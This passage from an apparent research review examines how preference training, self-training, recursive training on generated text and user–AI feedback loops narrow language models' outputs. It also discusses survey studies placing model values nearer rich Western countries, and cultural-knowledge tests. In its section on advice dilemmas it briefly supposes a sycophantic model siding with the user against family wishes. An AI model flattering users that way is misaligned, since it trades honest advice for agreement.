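Of two equally correct answers, the more typical may be clearer or better organised, in which case part of the estimated α reflects sound judgement. The formula also uses the base model's probabilities to measure what raters find familiar, and these may be a poor measure for cultural questions. A rater in Chennai may find idli the most familiar breakfast, however rare it is in web text, and her ratings would then counteract the base model's skew. Zhang and colleagues did not compare raters or questions by culture, so their estimate does not show whether ratings strengthen or weaken the skew on cultural questions.

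### Narrowing without typicality bias

Preference training can exaggerate a majority view even if raters don't favour typical answers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves this for a choice between two answers. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which converts shares of votes into differences in reward. If 60 per cent of raters prefer eggs to idli, the reward for eggs is higher by log(0.6/0.4). If the base probabilities are equal, the formula for π_opt gives odds of (0.6/0.4)^(1/β) for eggs against idli. At β = 1 the trained model would reproduce the vote, 60 to 40. At β = 0.1 the odds are about 58 to 1, so the trained model suggests eggs 98 per cent of the time.

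The same thing happens with choices that nobody cares about, such as which of two synonyms to use. The winner is whichever option most raters happen to prefer, so a pool of raters from Chennai could produce an equally extreme model that nearly always suggests idli.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the goal of maximising average reward over finished answers is enough by itself to cause mode collapse, the concentration of a model's answers on a few likely ones. It accepts that reward models and rater preferences also contribute. If the argument is right, models that learn from automatic checkers instead of human raters could also lose variety in their answers.

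Much of the narrowing can happen before preference training begins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two models, Think and Instruct, trained in the same three stages. Think lost its variety during supervised fine-tuning, which left little for direct preference optimization to remove. Instruct still had some variety after fine-tuning and lost much of it in the preference stage. The typicality formula describes only the preference stage, so it could explain far more of the change in Instruct than in Think. The study measured only the amount of variety, so it could not identify which perspectives disappeared.

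Supervised fine-tuning does not have to narrow a model, though. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. In the breakfast example, this chance is 0.6² + 0.25² + 0.1² + 0.05² = 0.435 for the base model and 0.71 after sharpening at γ = 2. Skobelev et al. fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three surveys, including the World Values Survey. Before fine-tuning, the median ratio of the model's chance of matching answers to people's was between 1.6 and 2.9 for three of the four models. With enough survey data, it came close to 1 for all four.

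Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the model's chance of a coincidence differs from the human one by at most the square root of the KL divergence between the human answers and the model's. A model that reproduces the human answers closely enough must therefore give answers with nearly the same variety.

A model can have the right amount of variety but the wrong mix, though. One that suggested idli 60 per cent of the time and eggs 5 per cent of the time would have the same score of 0.435. The result also depends on training the model on answers from the population it is supposed to match. More preference data would not have the same benefit because, as Skobelev and colleagues note, the distortions built into preference training persist however much data a developer collects.

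### A classifier that learns from its own guesses

The next loop, self-training confirmation bias, needs no raters at all. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied it in image classifiers, mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They kept the true labels of a few hundred or a few thousand images and treated the rest as unlabelled. Training then went as follows:

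1. The classifier trains for ten passes on the truly labelled images alone.
2. It assigns each unlabelled image a probability for every category, and the software stores these as "pseudo-labels".
3. The classifier trains on all the images, with the pseudo-labels standing in for true ones.
4. After each pass, the software replaces the pseudo-labels with the classifier's latest predictions, and the third step starts again.

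If the classifier gives a photograph of idli a 60 per cent chance of showing dumplings and the software records only the most likely category, the next round of training pushes that 60 per cent towards 100. Arazo and colleagues used a gentler method, storing the full set of probabilities, but they had to add a term that pushes each pseudo-label towards a single category because training could otherwise get stuck. The classifier's certainty about its wrong answers rose sharply during training. They write that the resulting model "will tend to resist new changes". This resembles the resistance in the last link of the four-link claim, although here it concerns labels for photographs.

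True labels help because they are the only part of the process that does not depend on the classifier's own predictions. With 500 true labels and batches of 100 images, an average batch contained one truly labelled image, while the other 99 reinforced the classifier's existing predictions. Arazo and colleagues reused the truly labelled images so that every batch contained at least 16 of them. They also tried mixup, which discourages overconfident predictions by blending two images and their labels in the same proportions (for example, 70 per cent dog and 30 per cent ship).

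Arazo and colleagues held out 5,000 validation images to compare settings. With neither measure, the error rate on these images was 52.44 per cent. It fell to 35.08 per cent with the extra true labels, to 32.10 per cent with mixup, and to 13.68 per cent with both. With 4,000 true labels, the error started lower, at 11.40 per cent, and the two measures together reduced it to 6.90 per cent. The measures were less reliable in other network designs. With 500 labels, one design had an error of 29.50 per cent despite both measures, until Arazo and colleagues added further measures.

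The experiment concerns errors that reinforce themselves. It doesn't test whether common categories crowd out rare ones, because all ten categories were equally common and the training included a term that assumed they were. A classifier that had seen few pictures of idli would probably make more mistakes on them, so the loop could well harm rare categories most, but Arazo and colleagues left unbalanced data for future work.

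Their remedy also requires correct labels, which exist for a photograph of a dog but not for a breakfast suggestion. For cultural defaults, a developer would have to use real people's choices instead, and would first have to decide which people to include.

### Training on text that models wrote

A similar loop can occur if developers train each new model on text generated by the last. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that rare cases disappear first. This deterioration is now widely known as model collapse.

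Rare items are easily lost when models train on the output of earlier models. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 texts about breakfast mentions a certain regional dish. A model learns the proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new texts, which become the only training data for the next model. The chance that none of the new texts mentions the dish is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, the next model gives the dish a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. If the process repeats, the chance of loss within five generations is about 73 per cent. A dish that appears in 100 of the original 1,000 texts is almost certain to survive all five.

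Chance alone does not favour the majority in this example. Over many repetitions, the dish's average share stays at one in a thousand, because in a few of them it becomes popular by luck. It usually disappears only because it starts so close to zero. If each model also sharpens its answers, the most common answer tends to gain share. If every generation went through preference training with γ = 2, and the next one copied its text exactly, two generations would have the same effect as one round with γ = 4. Eggs would rise from 60 to 97 per cent, as in the last column of the table.

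*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that build up over the generations. The first is finite sampling, which can miss rare cases. The others are limits on what a model can represent and imperfections in how it learns.

These results depend heavily on whether the old data is kept. In the breakfast example, each model learns only from its predecessor's text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) tested adding generated text to the original human text over successive rounds, and found that collapse no longer occurred. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves a similar result for linear regression, which fits a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) to data. The error grows without limit if each round replaces the data, but the expected error stays below a fixed bound if each round keeps all earlier data.

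Accumulated data dilute each new error. When each round replaces the data, it adds a random error of roughly the same size, so after 100 rounds the expected squared error is about 100 times that of a single round. When the data accumulate, the hundredth batch is only a hundredth of the total and shifts the result by about a hundredth as much. The expected squared errors then add up roughly as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, so the total stays below about 1.65 times that of a single round.

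Later work makes this answer less reassuring. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated data still ends up worse than one trained on real data alone, because the share of generated data keeps growing. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that adding a small, fixed proportion of human data in each round does not prevent collapse, and its own analysis concludes that more human data is needed than earlier work implied.

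A bound on the average error may also hide what happens to rare cases. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) forecasts the chance that a rare type of output falls below a set fraction of its original share within a given number of rounds. It allows the rare type to recover later, which is probably more realistic than the breakfast example because language models seldom give anything a probability of exactly zero. Users can still stop hearing about a dish if its probability becomes low enough.

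*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports an experiment on language models trained repeatedly on generated text, starting from Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies. Demographic disparities increased well before the ordinary signs of collapse appeared, even while the models were getting better at predicting text, so a developer who watched only the overall scores would have missed the change. The effect was strongest when models trained repeatedly on their own output. The experiment did not test cultural practices.

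*Position* (2026) argues that communities with little data in their languages have the most to lose, because their languages, dialects and viewpoints often already have low probabilities. It also accepts that catastrophic collapse is often an artefact of experiments that replace all the real data with synthetic data. Current practice is to mix the two. A little under half of the K2-Horizon corpus, for instance, is synthetic.

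Keeping the original text in the training data preserves only what that text contained. If Tagalog starts with a hundredth of its proportional share, keeping the text can at best maintain that share. A custom that arose after the crawl is missing from both the old pages and older models' output, so only new human text can add it to the training data.

### Evidence that comes back through the AI

Users can also be part of the loop, because they learn from chatbots and developers then train chatbots on what users write and prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines "lock-in" as a state in which one set of beliefs dominates and persists while the alternatives fade. Its mathematical model has *N* members, one AI system and *N* − 1 people, who all try to estimate an unknown number μ. In each round, every person takes a new, imprecise measurement of μ and combines it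 with the AI's latest estimate. The AI combines all the people's estimates and broadcasts the result.

Each estimate comes with a stated precision, which the recipient multiplies by a trust factor. The AI's trust in each person is λ1, and each person's trust in the AI is λ2. A recipient accepts the stated precision in full when the factor is 1, and treats the estimate as a tenth as precise as stated when it is 0.1.

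The problem comes from double-counting. A person's measurement enters the AI's estimate and returns to that person as part of the AI's answer. The person treats the answer as independent evidence and becomes more confident. That added confidence then feeds back into the AI, which passes it on to everyone else.

Suppose every person reports an estimate with a precision of 1. The AI multiplies the precision of each of the *N* − 1 reports by λ1 and adds the results, which gives (*N* − 1)λ1. Each person then multiplies the precision of the AI's answer by λ2, so each unit of precision that people report returns to each of them as (*N* − 1)λ1λ2 units. If this number is below 1, the recycled precision fades and new measurements gradually correct the early errors. If it is above 1, the recycled precision grows exponentially, while the precision of the real measurements grows only in proportion to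 time. New measurements soon have almost no effect, and the early errors persist.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the group's beliefs converge on the true value with probability 1 if (*N* − 1)λ1λ2 is at most 1, and with probability 0 if it is larger. (The printed theorem uses the symbol for the average of a person's own measurements, but the proof concerns the combined belief. The average would reach the true value in any case.) They also ran 15 simulations at each of several settings. The runs approached the true value when the product was 0.9, and every run settled on a false value when it was 1.1.

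Suppose *N* = 101, with 100 people and one AI. If both trust factors are 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, exactly at the threshold. If both are 0.05, the product is 0.25, and the recycled confidence shrinks with each trip round the loop. If both are 0.2, the product is 4, and ten trips multiply the recycled confidence by about a million. A group can therefore lock in even when its members treat every report as only a fifth as precise as stated.

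This conclusion depends on how trust changes with the size of the group. The threshold is low because the AI adds up the confidence of 100 people. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to trust each member less as a group grows, and suggest that a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a private talk with five friends. If the AI's trust in each person falls in exact proportion, so that λ1 = 1/(*N* − 1), then *N* cancels out and the product is λ2. Lock-in would then require λ2 above 1, which means that people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Some users may, but this is a much stronger condition than a trust of 0.1.

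Trust may also change as people learn. Qiu and colleagues extend the theorem to trust that differs between people and changes slowly, provided the equivalent of the product always stays above some constant greater than 1. If users realised that a chatbot was repeating their own views to them, they could lower their trust enough to stop the loop. Chatbots also get some of their ability from sources other than their users, and people sometimes check facts. Qiu and colleagues say it is an open question how strongly these factors counteract the loop.

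The most important assumption for cultural bias is that μ has a true value, so that people are all measuring the same thing and differ only because their measurements are imprecise. This suits a question such as whether a food additive is safe, but not what to eat for breakfast or how children should treat their elders, where people may differ because they live differently. A group could still lose its variety of answers to such questions, but the theorem does not cover them, and "converging on a false value" has no clear meaning there.

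Lock-in in this model also does not inherently favor the dominant culture. The early errors are random, so the group may settle above or below the true value, perhaps quite close to it. The theorem gives more direct support to the idea that the group resists new evidence than to the idea that the majority's view wins. The majority's view would win if most of the early evidence came from the majority, but that is an additional assumption.

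Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language, and separately looked for signs of it in real chat logs. In the simulation, GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played 100 agents, or simulated people, and the authority they consulted. The topics came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. The authority combined the agents' opinions into one view and shared it with them, and the agents then revised their opinions. A larger model, GPT-4.1, placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

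On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, opinions began in two clusters and were extremely concentrated after 200 rounds. Qiu and colleagues report that the result held across eight runs.

The instructions made this outcome more likely. They described the authority as having expertise, limited each opinion to fewer than ten words, and required an unambiguous stance, explicitly ruling out the answer that the issue was complex. They required the authority to choose from the opinions already present, which left little room for a new one. The agents received no new evidence about the topic, whereas in the mathematical model new measurements protect the group when trust is low. Because all 100 agents were copies of the same language model, they may have converged partly because they shared its leanings. The simulation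 illustrates how lock-in might look, but it is weak evidence that a varied group of people would behave this way.

### A majority, a minority and one AI

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a large group and a small one, a distinction the lock-in model leaves out. Each person starts with one imprecise signal about an unknown number, then repeatedly averages the beliefs of the people they listen to, who mostly belong to their own group. An AI system trains on a weighted average of everyone's beliefs, and people mix its output into their own views. Everyone eventually agrees on a value, and the paper measures how far that value lies from the simple average of all the original signals, which is the best estimate available.

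Segregation distorts the result even without AI. Suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority, so its fair share of influence is 67 per cent. If people are five times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group as to an outsider, the majority's influence on the final belief is 76 per cent. As segregation increases further, that influence rises towards a limit of 80 per cent.

For this example, the theorem of Acemoglu and colleagues implies that the AI makes the outcome worse at every level of segregation if its training gives the majority more than 80 per cent of the weight. Such training data are more skewed than the network could become by itself, so the AI can only increase the skew.

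Giving the minority extra weight in training does not reliably correct the skew. When people rely on the AI only slightly, giving the minority more than half of the training weight improves the outcome at moderate levels of segregation. It overcorrects when the groups mix freely and worsens the outcome when they hardly mix.

The speed of retraining also matters. If the AI updates too quickly, it keeps learning from beliefs it has just shaped, and practically no choice of weights improves on having no AI across the whole range of conditions that Acemoglu and colleagues consider. If it updates slowly enough, some choices do. This seems to contradict the argument that frequent retraining would relieve value lock, but in this model no new information arrives after the start, so a slow system never falls behind events. In practice, developers have to weigh the risk of an AI learning from its own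 influence against the risk of it going out of date.

In a version of the model with two topics, each group had first-hand knowledge of one topic, and a local AI system was trained only on that group's beliefs about it. These local systems improved learning on both topics compared with having no AI. Replacing them with a single global system made learning worse on at least one topic. As in the lock-in model, each topic had a true answer, so the result concerns local knowledge and does not directly cover local values.

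"Majority" in these results means the larger group of people, but the skew of the web does not follow population size. English speakers, for example, are over-represented online but are a minority of the world's population. The theorem about majorities fits better within a single country, where the largest group often also writes most of the text.

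## Survey questions put to models and compared with human answers

To measure the tilt of a finished model, researchers most often compare its answers to survey questions with those of people in many countries.

### From answers to distances

The researcher chooses questions with known national results, usually from the World Values Survey (WVS). The model answers each question many times, because its answers can vary between runs and with small changes in wording. The researcher averages these answers, puts them on the same scale as the national averages, and measures how far the model's average is from each country's.

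Suppose a questionnaire has only two questions, each answered on a scale from 1 to 10. One is about how important religion is in the respondent's life, and the other is about how acceptable divorce is. A model's answers average 4 on religion and 8 on divorce. The table compares these averages with those of three invented countries.

| | Religion | Divorce | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
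| Model | 4 | 8 | – |
| Country A | 3 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Country B | 6 | 5 | 3.6 |
| Country C | 9 | 2 | 7.8 |

The distance is measured in a straight line on a graph with one axis for each question. For Country B, it is √((4 − 6)² + (8 − 5)²) = √13, or about 3.6. The model's answers are closest to Country A's and farthest from Country C's, so the researcher would report a tilt towards A.

No single set of answers can be close to every country. This model is 4.1 from the three countries on average, but a model that gave exactly the average of their answers (6 and 5) would still be 2.8 away. Only the excess over 2.8, and its direction, indicate a tilt. A model can also be far from even the nearest country. A model that answered 1 to both questions would be nearest to Country B but 6.4 away from it, whereas B is only 4.2 from each of the other two countries.

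Real studies use more questions and usually standardize the answers, so that a question with ten options does not count more than one with three. Many then reduce the results to the two dimensions of the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, gender equality and participation in public life.

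### Five OpenAI models on the cultural map

Researchers were testing models this way before ChatGPT appeared. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes tests of Google's LaMDA and PaLM with adapted WVS questions between December 2021 and November 2022. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from the WVS and Pew surveys, and found that a model's answers resembled opinion in some countries, including the United States, more than in others. Atari and colleagues found in *Which Humans?* (2023) that a model's answers on psychological measures were unlike those of most populations and closest to those of WEIRD ones.

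*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) is the reference study for this method. The published version, from 2024, covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (May 2024), all since overtaken by newer models. Tao and colleagues used the ten questions behind the cultural map, which cover topics such as happiness, trust in other people, the importance of God, national pride, and whether abortion is justifiable. They told each model to answer as "an average human being" and repeated every question with ten versions of that description, except for GPT-3, where they used only one because OpenAI discontinued the model. They then placed each model's average answers on a map of 107 countries and territories.

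All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was 0.24 from Sweden and 5.14 from Jordan. All five leaned towards self-expression values. Their positions between traditional and secular values varied more, with no trend over time.

### Tests of newer models

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) found the same tilt in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, which repeated the study with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Ten of the models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten were in its self-expression half when the prompt had a neutral tone. Nine of the 12 models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

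Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested four larger and newer models on 40 countries: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus and Claude Opus 4.8. They asked each model to estimate how a population's answers would divide between the options. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest survey result on the paper's map, which uses different units from Tao and colleagues' map. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the paper's map, so an estimate at the centre would have been closer. The models' default estimates are therefore off-centre, but by much less than 0.49 to 0.62 units. They are also forecasts of what people would say, which may differ from the answers a model gives when the prompt mentions no population.

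Naming the country reduced the distances to between 0.15 and 0.24. Even then, all four models except Gemini placed countries 0.04 to 0.12 units too far towards self-expression values.

Daryani and colleagues also tested whether models keep up with changing values, which bears on the idea of value lock. For each country, they looked for the survey round that best matched the model's answer when the prompt named no year. On average, this round was 4.5 years older than the latest survey for Gemini and 7.0 years older for Claude. The method exaggerates the lag, because a model that misses at random can match an earlier survey but never a future one. Another result, which does not have this problem, comes from ten countries whose values had moved clearly in one direction. The models typically reproduced only 45 to 68 per cent of the movement between the first and last surveys, though they usually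 had the direction right.

A model can be nearest to a Western country without closely resembling its people. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 WVS respondents on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and self-direction. The two most different countries were 0.484 units apart, and most models were farther than that from their closest country. Of 21 representative models, 11 also gave less varied answers than the people of any country. Some of the gap may come from the difference in tasks, because the models responded to 625 scenarios designed for the study, while the people had answered a survey.

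Models from different countries may also differ from each other. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, report that Western models consistently put autonomy first, while Chinese models favoured harmony. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found almost no such difference between five American and five Chinese models. They gave the models 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had them choose among four possible actions at a time, each reflecting a different value. Any two models' patterns of choice correlated at 0.99 or higher. The models' average choices also correlated at 0.99 with those of 47 Americans, so the actions that reflected some values may have been better advice. If so, the test could have missed the kind of difference that Kan and colleagues describe.

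### Advice on personal dilemmas

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked models for advice instead of giving them a questionnaire, which makes it obvious that the subject is values. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each received ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or whether to leave ageing parents for a job abroad. The study covered ten countries. For the United States, the prompts were in English and named no country. For each of the other nine, every dilemma came in three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. This produced 840 answers.

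Two other AI models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored every answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged the two scores and subtracted a World Values Survey figure for the user's country. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figure. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. It was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85. Japan was the only country for which the advice was less individualist than the survey figure, by 0.43 points.

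These gaps are unreliable because several of the question numbers in the audit refer to different questions in the World Values Survey. The audit uses Q45 for attitudes to divorce, but the catalogue entry for the World Values Survey (2024) lists it as greater respect for authority. The audit uses Q71 for deference to authority, but in the survey it is about confidence in the government. The audit uses Q31 for obedience, but in the survey it is the statement that men make better business executives than women. If the national figures came from the questions with these numbers, the audit compared advice about unhappy marriages with opinions about authority.

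The scaling causes a further problem. Japan's survey figure was 5, the maximum, for four of the ten dilemmas, so advice to Japanese users could not have come out as too individualist on those. Nigeria's figure was 1, the minimum, for both marriage dilemmas, so advice to Nigerians could not have come out as too collectivist there. These limits may explain much of the contrast between the two countries.

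The judges' raw scores do not depend on the survey. On a scale where 3 is neutral, they averaged 4.23 for the American prompts and between 3.5 and 4.4 for every version in eight of the other nine countries. For India, the averages were close to neutral, from 2.93 to 3.15. The comparison between models also remains valid, because all three received the same prompts. Gemini's advice scored a little over 0.4 points lower than the other two models' advice.

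The accuracy of the raw scores depends on the judges. Their scores had a correlation of 0.575, so one judge's scores account for only about a third of the variation in the other's. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that both may share the individualist bias of the models they scored, and nobody from the ten countries checked their work. A constant bias in the judges would shift every score equally, which would preserve the differences between models but make the distance from neutral meaningless. The judges' instructions also named the user's country, which could have influenced them. The design accidentally provides a check on this, because the prompts that named no country were the same for the United States and Nigeria, where the study used English as the local language. The average scores for the two countries were nearly equal, at 4.23 and 4.17.

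The dilemmas may favour individualist advice. In several, the user has a strong personal wish and the family opposes it. One student hates a degree course that the parents chose and feels "suffocated". A sycophantic model would side with the user and so look individualist. To distinguish sycophancy from individualist bias, a researcher could reverse the wishes, for example with a student who wants to finish the course for the parents' sake while friends urge a change.

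### Wording, order and forced choices

A model's survey answers can change for reasons unrelated to culture. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five leading models of the time. They reversed the order of the answer options, or had the model reply with an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the human answers of different countries.

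A model may show a preference only when a survey has no neutral option. Mazeika and colleagues concluded from two-option questions that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale without a midpoint, and its answers again favoured some countries. When they added a midpoint, GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison.

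The ranking may still be meaningful. The neutral answer may be a polite formula learned in training, and a chatbot that has to suggest one breakfast has no neutral option. But a forced choice looks the same whether the preference is slight or firm, so it is poor evidence of how strong a bias is.

Nguyen and Ahmad measured the instability in more detail. They asked each question in 30 versions, with ten wordings in each of three tones, and also repeated one version ten times. For every model and question, they then calculated

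noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same prompt, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the prompt's 30 versions, and σ_culture is the standard deviation between different models' average answers. If these were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the ratio would be (0.3 + 0.5) / 0.6, or about 1.3, and the noise would exceed the differences between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 usable cases, or 42 per cent. A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units, comparable to the distance between countries.

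Nguyen and Ahmad take this as a warning against inferring a model's cultural position from its coordinates. The warning is well founded for comparisons between models, because calling one model more Dutch and another more Finnish requires much steadier measurements than most studies provide. But the ratio does not test whether the models share a tilt. If they all gave similar Western answers, σ_culture would be small and the ratio high despite the shared tilt. Ten models all fell in the self-expression half of the map, which is better evidence that they share one. Khan and colleagues likewise write that their results do not make such evaluations "fundamentally invalid".

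Refusals are harder to deal with than noise because averaging over more prompts cannot supply the missing answers. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions. AceGPT, a model with further training on Arabic text, refused the question about national pride. Much of the separation between countries on the map comes from questions of this kind.

### Stated values and choices

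People's answers to values surveys are related to their behaviour. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of models. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that the values models express in questionnaires often differ from those they show in open-ended exchanges.

Huang and colleagues gave a standard values questionnaire to the same ten models that had answered the Reddit dilemmas. The correlation between the values a model stated and those its choices reflected averaged 0.32, so a survey result is a poor guide to the advice a user will receive. The correlation was also weak for the 47 people, at 0.41. The choices were less sensitive to wording than the questionnaire answers.

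The size of this gap depends on which answers researchers allow, so a single figure such as 0.32 applies to only one set of answer options. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when models could stay neutral on abstract questions about values, their remaining preferences matched their forced choices in concrete cases much better. When they could also stay neutral in the concrete cases, many kept answering "depends" or "equal preference", and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

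### The people behind a national average

If half of a country's people answer 1 to a survey question on a ten-point scale and the other half answer 9, a model that answers 5 matches the national average but gives an answer that nobody in the country chose.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, avoided national averages by comparing models with individuals. They put questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, 20 times each. They compared each model's most frequent answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. A person's agreement with a model on one question was

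1 − |*a*_person − *a*_model| / *R*,

where the two *a*'s are the answers and *R* is the number of answer options. They then averaged this over all the questions.

People in Sweden agreed most with the models and people in Bulgaria least, a difference of 0.09 on the scale from 0 to 1. Agreement also varied with class and religion. It rose with education and financial comfort. People who found it easiest to live on their household income scored 0.04 higher than those who found it hardest, and Protestants scored about 0.05 higher than Muslims. Depending on the model, country alone explained between 7 and 28 per cent of the variation between individuals, at least as much as 15 social characteristics combined. Adjusting for the social make-up of each country barely changed the national differences, so country is a useful category.

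Averaging individual scores over everyone can still mislead. In the divided country, a model that answers 5 scores 0.6 with every citizen. A model that answers 1 scores 1.0 with half the citizens and 0.2 with the other half, which also averages 0.6. Researchers would see the difference only by scoring each group separately.

A model can also score well by avoiding extremes. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall agreement, 0.745, but it tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that earlier models' answers for different countries also clustered near the middle on nearly all of six cultural dimensions.

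Averages also don't show how people's answers to different questions are related. In many countries, a person who considers religion very important is less likely to accept divorce. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) criticizes previous studies for treating each question separately. A model could match a country's average on every question while combining the answers in a way that few people there would.

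### Possible causes of the tilt

Tao and colleagues suggested that their result might stem from the English prompts, the skew of the training text, or the values of a development team based in the United States. They also suggested that human feedback had made GPT-3.5 Turbo more secular, but called their account of these shifts speculative because OpenAI had disclosed little about its later training.

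Prompting in English probably explains little of the gap between models' answers and people's. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 WVS questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With English prompts that named no country, the average gap was 0.31 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that is unavoidable, because the model gives one answer where people give many. If people split 60 to 40 between two options, even the best single answer leaves a gap of 0.4. Asking in the local language narrowed the average gap by 0.012 for Gemini and widened it by between 0.005 and 0.034 for the other three. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality, also found that the language of a prompt shifted models' answers, but it found no reliable link between those shifts and the WVS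 values of the language's speakers.

The survey evidence is mixed on whether training text causes the bias. The Chinese-developed Qwen 2.5 models in Nguyen and Ahmad's study were trained on a large amount of Chinese text but still landed in the self-expression half of the map. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore doubt that the composition of the data explains the lean toward self-expression, and suspect that the questionnaire does, since they gave it only in English. But Qwen may also have learned a great deal from English text. AceGPT would have been a more direct test, since its developers trained it further on Arabic text, but it could not be placed on the map because of its refusals.

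If the amount of text were the main cause, models should also do worst with the people and countries that write least online. In Europe, people who spent little or no time on the internet agreed with the models more than average, as did those who spent the most. Daryani and colleagues found the smallest errors for Iran, while Japan and South Korea, which have plenty of text online, were among the five countries with the largest errors. This evidence is indirect, because people who avoid the internet differ from others in many ways, and a country's web pages may reflect little of its values. It still counts against the idea that more text simply brings a model closer to the people who wrote it.

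Kan and colleagues attribute the contrast between autonomy and harmony to pretraining followed by human feedback. Comparing finished Western and Chinese models cannot separate the effects of these two stages, because the models differ in both, as well as in their developers' policies.

Those policies alone could produce a tilt in survey answers. Self-expression values include tolerance of homosexuality and support for gender equality, and developers commonly train models not to make prejudiced statements. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini always answered 10, the maximum, whereas a country would average 10 only if every respondent gave that answer. Such training would move a model towards Sweden on the map even if its pretraining text matched the world's population exactly. The surveys are good evidence that many models state values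 closer to those of rich Western countries, but researchers have to change the data or the training and repeat the survey to find out which stage of training is responsible.

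## Tests of cultural knowledge and default choices

A model whose answers reflect Swedish values may still correctly answer what Ethiopians eat for breakfast, so researchers test practices separately from values. Some of these tests measure knowledge, some measure whether a model uses it in context, and others measure the model's default choices. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another.

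A knowledge question names a culture and asks for a fact, such as what preschool children in Ethiopia commonly eat as a snack.

A test of use in context gives the model cultural clues and checks whether it uses them. In an Arabic example, someone praises their own Arab cooking and then writes "today I made", followed by a gap for the model to fill. Lasagne would be a poor guess, even though the text contains no explicit question about culture.

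A test of defaults uses prompts that give no clues about which culture is meant. In another Arabic example, the writer describes eating something worse than any other food, and the name of the food is left blank. Any dish could fill the blank, so no single answer is wrong, and a bias toward one culture's dishes shows only across many answers.

### What models know about daily life

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) aims to test facts that everyone in a place knows but few people write down, such as which spices they cook with. At least two people from each of 16 countries and regions wrote questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that made sense in only one country, which left 500 templates. They inserted each country's name into every template, and native speakers translated the questions into the local languages.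 Five local people then gave up to three answers each to every question.

A model's short answer counts as correct if it matches any answer from those five people. In the multiple-choice version, the wrong options come from other countries' answers.

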